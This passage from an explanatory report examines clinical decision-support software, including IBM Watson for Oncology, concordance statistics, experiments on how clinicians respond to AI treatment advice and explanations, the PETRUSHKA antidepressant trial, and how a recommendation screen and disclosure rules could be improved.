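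These details come from internal IBM slides that STAT obtained in 2018. STAT's report is now in the AI Incident Database. Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented the slides in June and July 2017, according to Healthcare Dive. The slides included "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified. A doctor at a Florida hospital told the company, "We bought it for marketing", and said the product was unusable in most cases.

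IBM called the story "not an accurate or timely representation" (Fortune, 2018). The company said the software by then covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. Recent updates had added national guidelines for several cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe advice had come up in system testing and had never gone to patients, and that the training had begun with real patients' data before IBM turned to synthetic cases (Advisory Board, 2018).

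The hospital's distinction is fair, since testing is meant to find bad recommendations, and STAT reported no deaths from the advice. But the reply does not address the method. A hospital in another country that bought the software was getting the treatment preferences of a few New York doctors, a concern that Gizmodo also raised. The invented cases might at least have been a starting point if the recommendations had then been corrected against real patients' outcomes. Without that correction, adding more cases only makes the software reproduce the specialists' opinions more faithfully.

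### Why agreement with doctors is not evidence of benefit

Most published studies of Watson measured *concordance*, the share of patients for whom its advice matched the hospital doctors' advice. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects many of the results.

| Where | Breast | Lung | Colon | Rectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% | 93% |
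| Thailand, 2017, past cases | 70% | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| Thailand, 2017, new cases | 72% | 87% | 95% | 76% |
| China | 79% | 97% | 89% (stage II only) | – |

The disagreements in Thailand often came from regional guidelines, while those in the Chinese breast and lung cases came mainly from what patients could afford. In *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a Shanghai hospital's doctors agreed with Watson in 91% of 250 cases, but in only 72% of stage II rectal cancers.

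If the software and the doctors choose the same treatment for 90 of 100 patients, concordance is 90%, and the software can help or harm only the other ten. If its choice would succeed in 70% of those ten and the doctors' choice in 50%, following the software adds two successes. If the percentages are reversed, following it results in two fewer. Concordance is 90% in both cases. A program that always agreed with the doctors would have 100% concordance but would not change any patient's treatment.

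Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that both sides share. For example, the New York specialists and the local doctors could all favour a drug that later proves useless.

The way researchers count matches can raise the agreement rate further. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice was in Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" category. If software puts three of five possible treatments in those two categories, a doctor who picked at random would agree with it 60% of the time.

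Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, also looked at prognosis in patients with stomach cancer. Doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is too frail for it, so comparing survival between patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice and those whose treatment didn't has the same problem as the sepsis studies.

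A hospital can infer from high concordance that the software roughly reproduces accepted practice. Such software could be useful where specialists are scarce, provided that the practice is good and patients can afford the recommended treatments.

### Questions to ask of a number on the screen

A clinician could have found most of these faults without any statistics, by asking where the number came from.

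| | VBAC calculator | Adjuvant! Online | Watson for Oncology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in the data? | Women who attempted labour in 1999–2002 | US women aged 36–69, plus trial patients | Mostly invented patients |
| What were they compared with? | Nothing | Trial patients who went without the treatment | No one |
| What care did they receive? | Labour care from a time when doctors intervened sooner | American cancer care | None |
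| Was the number built for this decision? | No, it leaves out the planned caesarean | Yes, for women like those in the data | It gave no number, only specialists' preferences |

The answers depend on the patient as well as the tool. Adjuvant! was a reasonable choice for a 55-year-old American deciding about chemotherapy, but a poor one for a 75-year-old Dutch woman. A doctor can't be expected to look up the data behind each percentage during a ten-minute appointment, so the developer should display the answers beside it. For the birth calculator, one line would be enough: "Success among women who chose to attempt labour, 1999–2002. Does not compare labour with a planned caesarean."

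## How clinicians respond to a recommended treatment

A warning beside a percentage protects patients only if the clinician takes it into account. Clinicians can err by following advice that is worse than their own plan (*over-reliance*) or by rejecting advice that is better (*under-reliance*). Researchers measure both errors by giving clinicians written or simulated cases, including some bad advice, and seeing how the clinicians' choices change.

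### Choosing an antidepressant with good and bad advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 short cases of depression. Five cases came without advice. The other 12 came with a drug recommendation that the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as a machine-learning model's, and eight of these were right and four wrong. Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each case as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a worst one (0), and a clinician's score for each case was the rating of the drug they picked.

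| | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 |
| Right advice | 0.384 |
| Wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Following the advice every time | 0.667 |

Clinicians scored lower with wrong advice and higher with right advice, but only the drop was statistically significant. Across all 12 cases with advice, they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it. Wrong advice misled some of them, even though they ignored most of the right advice.

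At face value, these averages mean that right advice added 0.027 and wrong advice subtracted 0.058, so the software would have to be right 68% of the time to do no harm overall. It was right 67% of the time in the experiment.

The clinicians felt about as confident after wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as with no advice (3.67), so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the bad choices. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% of those who were "extremely familiar" with it. But the more familiar clinicians also tended to score lower, so their scepticism did not help them choose better drugs.

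The scores measure agreement with five specialists, so if the specialists were wrong about a drug, a clinician who chose better would score lower. The concordance figures for Watson for Oncology have the same weakness.

### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic setting in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, and for each one prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and prescribed again. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made the doses dangerously high or low for two of the six patients.

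Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. A nurse followed a script to try to change their minds, but only 5% of attempts succeeded. However, the doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

Suppose real software makes unsafe recommendations in five cases out of 100. At the same rates, doctors would stop about four of the five unsafe recommendations and 28 of the 95 safe ones, so nearly seven in eight of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping a safe recommendation does no harm if the doctor's own plan is just as good, but a hospital would gain little from software that doctors overruled so often.

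The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for an experienced doctor to recognise. If a treatment ranking engine put four ordinary blood pressure drugs in the wrong order, a doctor could not recognise the error in the same way, because any of the four would be a reasonable prescription.

### Doctors who adjusted the advice

Doctors may also use a recommendation to rethink their own plan, without accepting or rejecting it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this among 228 American critical care physicians.

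For each patient, the software finds the 100 most similar four-hour periods in past records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest hospital death rate. If those 100 periods were split evenly among the 12 possible treatment plans, each plan would have about eight. Even if 20% of patients died whatever the plan, there would be an 89% chance that at least one plan had no deaths, and the software would recommend one with no deaths.

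The software scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61) in a test that used weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 other patients. But for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower, although the interval (−6.24 to 1.38) included zero. The researchers chose six complex cases for their experiment because doctors need the most help with such cases and the software seemed least reliable on them.

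Each physician made decisions on four to six cases, one of them without advice. For the others, the researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three kinds of advice. Five experts had rated the 14 to 16 possible plans for each case without seeing the software's output.

| What the physician saw | Chose a top-rated plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
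| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. They also did better than physicians who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002) and physicians who saw no advice, though the latter difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

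Part of the reason seems to be that physicians modified poor recommendations, for example by accepting the fluid dose but changing the vasopressors. When the advice was poor, 39% of choices were one step away from the recommended plan, compared with 26% without advice, though the increase was not quite statistically significant. One physician wrote that the software "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". Others complied, and the share who chose exactly the recommended plan rose from 8% to 27%, with no clear difference between good and poor advice.

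When the software wrongly warned against good options, physicians chose those options 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% when they had no advice.

If poor advice helps by making doctors think again, a prompt such as "Are you sure?" might work just as well. The experiment had no group that received only such a prompt, so it can't show whether the content of the recommendation mattered.

### Why an explanation may not expose a bad recommendation

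Developers often add an explanation, hoping doctors will use it to catch mistakes. A common type lists the patient characteristics that most influenced the software's output.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested how AI suggestions affect what 86 intensive care doctors prescribe. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor saw either no extra information, what colleagues had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with an explanation.

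| Average difference from doses prescribed without extra information | Fluid, ml/hour | Vasopressor, µg/kg/min |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of AI suggestion had a statistically significant influence on the doses doctors chose, while colleagues' doses did not. Adding the explanation made no noticeable difference. The averages count higher and lower doses alike, so they include some ordinary disagreement between doctors. Because nobody knows the best dose for these patients, the study can show how much the software influenced doctors' doses but not whether it improved them.

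Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the advice more closely. A hospital therefore cannot tell from staff ratings whether explanations affect prescribing.

In the antidepressant experiment, explanations did not protect clinicians against wrong recommendations. Clinicians scored 0.357 unaided, 0.298 when they saw a wrong recommendation alone, and 0.262 when it came with a list of influential features from the patient's history. Only the last score was significantly below the unaided one, although the difference between 0.298 and 0.262 may be due to chance. When the explanation instead used prescribing rules written by specialists, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia, clinicians scored 0.327, which was not significantly different from their scores with the other explanations.

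One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients. A list of the features that led a model to choose venlafaxine gives the clinician reasons to prescribe it, but the clinician still has to remember that the patient's heart disease is a reason not to.

Doctors may not read the explanation closely. On the simulated ward, Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors, who looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones. They did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, or go back to the chart or the monitor more often to work out what was wrong.

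Even a doctor who studied an explanation carefully could miss the most serious fault in a treatment ranking engine. In the earlier example of 80-year-olds, drug A looked better than drug B because doctors gave B to frail patients and nobody recorded frailty. An explanation could accurately list age, kidney function and past illnesses as the main influences on the estimate, but it would leave out frailty because the software had no data on it. The doctor would learn more from a description of which patients got each drug and why.

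### The AI Clinician in London hospitals

Experiments with invented or past patients can't show what happens to people whose doctors use the advice. The developers of the AI Clinician, the sepsis dosing software, planned two studies, called XP1 and XP2, to bring it closer to use in London hospitals.

XP1 used "shadow mode", in which the software makes recommendations from hospital records but the treating doctors don't see them. Other intensive care doctors would compare the software's doses with their own and rate the software's from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, researchers would show clinicians the recommendations in a second stage to find out whether they accepted them.

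MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists a target of 15 participants. It also includes the team's estimate that the software could cut deaths by 10% in relative terms, saving over 1,000 lives a year in the UK. That reduction is far smaller than the nearly 90% implied by the software's 2018 score.

XP2 would run the software in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants (MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*). Doctors would report whether they intended to change a prescription because of the advice, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose. The study was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial. It had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the software improved survival.

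The developers planned to finish XP2 in June 2023 (Syfrah, 2023, on a website that copies trial registrations) and XP1 in August 2024 (Syfrah, 2022). Both entries list the study's status as unknown, and the developers last updated them in February and October 2023. They do not appear to have published results from either study. Eight years after the original paper, there is still no public evidence of how patients fare when their doctors see the AI Clinician's recommendations.

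### PETRUSHKA, a tool tested on patients

The evidence is better for PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool from the University of Oxford that helps patients and clinicians choose an antidepressant. It follows the approach Harrell recommends, using patient records to estimate a patient's expected outcome and trials to compare the drugs.

Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, describe how it works. From English general practice records, the developers took 187,757 patients on fluoxetine and built a model of how severe a patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on that drug. They then used 130 double-blind trials with about 40,000 participants to estimate how each of 15 other antidepressants compares with fluoxetine for patients with particular characteristics. The prediction for drug X is

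outcome on X = outcome on fluoxetine (from records) + difference between X and fluoxetine (from trials).

Suppose a model based on past records predicts that a patient will score 12 on a depression scale after eight weeks on fluoxetine. If trials suggest that escitalopram would lower the score by one more point, the prediction for escitalopram is 11. The fluoxetine model was wrong by an average of 4.6 points, a large error, when tested on patients whose data weren't used to develop it. But this error doesn't affect which drug looks more effective, because the difference between them comes from the trials alone.

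The tool predicts the chance of stopping treatment in a similar way. If 30% of patients like this one would stop fluoxetine, and another drug's odds ratio for stopping compared with fluoxetine is 0.8 in trials, about 26% would stop the other drug. For side effects, the developers used only trials because the general practice records were incomplete.

Effectiveness, the chance of stopping treatment and side effects each count for a third of a drug's overall score. The side effects that a patient most wants to avoid determine how the side-effect third is divided. The tool then shows the three highest-scoring drugs, the predicted chance of each side effect the patient selected, and up to five dots for the strength of each recommendation. It reveals a drug's name only after the patient and clinician select it. The tool takes about three minutes to use, according to the University of Oxford's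 *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

The trial, published in *JAMA* in March 2026, randomly assigned 540 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK to PETRUSHKA or usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group (41 of 241) had stopped the drug they were first prescribed, compared with 27% (69 of 252) in the usual care group (adjusted relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). The tool kept about one more patient in ten on the first drug. Fewer patients in the PETRUSHKA group stopped because of side effects (9%, compared with 16%).

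The evidence that patients felt better is weaker. Their own ratings of depression did not differ between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group scored 1.92 points lower on a 27-point scale, but only 129 patients in each group supplied that score. Patients also knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug, which could have affected their ratings. Psychiatric assessors who did not know found no significant difference in symptoms at either time (*Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool*, Psychiatric News Alert, 2026).

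The investigators suggest that PETRUSHKA is more useful to family doctors than to psychiatrists, who have more experience with different antidepressants. *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that in primary care, 16% of the PETRUSHKA group and 28% of the usual care group stopped their first drug. Subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves 33 treated by psychiatrists, of whom five of 15 stopped with PETRUSHKA and three of 18 without it. The suggestion is plausible, but 33 patients are far too few to test it.

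It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from tailoring the drug to the patient. Doctors in the usual care group prescribed sertraline to 52% of patients, while 81% of the PETRUSHKA group got mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine. If patients in general are more likely to stay on those three drugs, simply telling doctors to prescribe them more often might achieve the same result. Patients might also have stayed on their drug longer because they had discussed side effects with their doctor and helped choose it.

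Gratzer (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that a double-blind trial would have been unethical, because a placebo version of the tool would have given random recommendations that could harm patients. But a comparison group could have had the same conversation about side effects and then received a sensible standard drug, which would have shown how much the personalized predictions add.

In the accompanying editorial, Gregory Simon emphasised patients' preferences, which he said appear to offer "important clinical benefit with little risk, cost, or treatment delay". A randomised trial supports the finding that patients who used PETRUSHKA were more likely to stay on their first drug, whatever the reason.

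### What the screen should show

The blood pressure panel from the beginning of this report can illustrate a better display. The original screen ranked four drugs for a 58-year-old man by the share of past patients whose blood pressure came under control. Suppose the man has mild hypertension, and the developer now counts only new users with the same condition. The figures for losartan and lisinopril are newly invented, and the others come from the earlier table.

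| Drug | Original screen | Comparable patients | Redesigned screen: estimated control at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine | 56% | 200 | 80% (74% to 86%) |
| Hydrochlorothiazide | 69% | 800 | 75% (72% to 78%) |
| Lisinopril | 61% | 400 | 78% (74% to 82%) |
| Losartan | 64% | 14 | No reliable comparison |

Above the table, the new screen would say:

> Past records do not show a clear difference between these drugs for this patient.

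Below it would be a short note:

> These estimates come from records of ordinary care, not from a trial. They assume that, among patients with mild hypertension, doctors' reasons for choosing a drug did not affect the result. The records do not include home blood pressure readings, diet, or how reliably patients take their medicines. Gout, swollen ankles, and cough are not among the outcomes shown.

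The drugs are in alphabetical order because the data don't justify a ranking. Amlodipine's success rate is five percentage points higher than hydrochlorothiazide's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 11. A hidden factor that changed the chance of success by 20 points could also produce the whole gap if it were only 25 percentage points more common among patients on one of the drugs.

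The screen should show a message instead of a success rate when too few patients have taken a drug. If 12 of the 14 patients on losartan had their blood pressure under control, sorting by success rate would put losartan first at 86%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The developer should set the minimum number of patients in advance, because it is tempting to relax a limit that hides an impressive result. The same message should appear when many patients have taken the drug but hardly any of them resemble the one in the consultation.

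The wording of each percentage should also show whether it is a count or a causal estimate. "80% of similar patients who took amlodipine had their blood pressure controlled" describes what happened. "If patients like this one took amlodipine, we estimate that 80% would have their blood pressure controlled" is a causal claim, which needs a defensible adjustment for confounding. Software that only counts outcomes should use the first wording and not rank the drugs.

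But more information can make a screen harder to use. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, a physician who saw several options found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The researchers suggest showing the simplest message first and letting doctors open the details. In the redesigned panel, that message would be the sentence above the table. It lets the doctor and patient choose by side effects, price or convenience.

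*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of sepsis displays, found that showing participants what other clinicians had done led many of them to question their first choice. Pointing out a patient's unusual features then helped them revise their assessment. A blood pressure panel could likewise point out, for example, that the patient has had gout.

Nobody has tested this redesign. A developer could randomly show doctors the old or new screen and record how many choose hydrochlorothiazide just because it is at the top. Including some cases with a clear difference between the drugs would show whether the caveats lead doctors to ignore good evidence.

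### What developers have to disclose

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on this exemption for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The experiments with explanations suggest that doctors can miss a mistake in a recommendation even when they are given the basis for it.

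From January 2025, a separate federal rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified health records software to give users access to details of the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use, the data used to build it and its test results. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing this requirement. A hospital would therefore be safer requiring these details in its contract with the developer than relying on the rule.

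The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Developers of such systems will have to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. They will also have to design the systems so that users can stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed a delay.

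None of these rules expressly requires a developer to say whether a percentage is a prognosis or an estimate of what a treatment would do.
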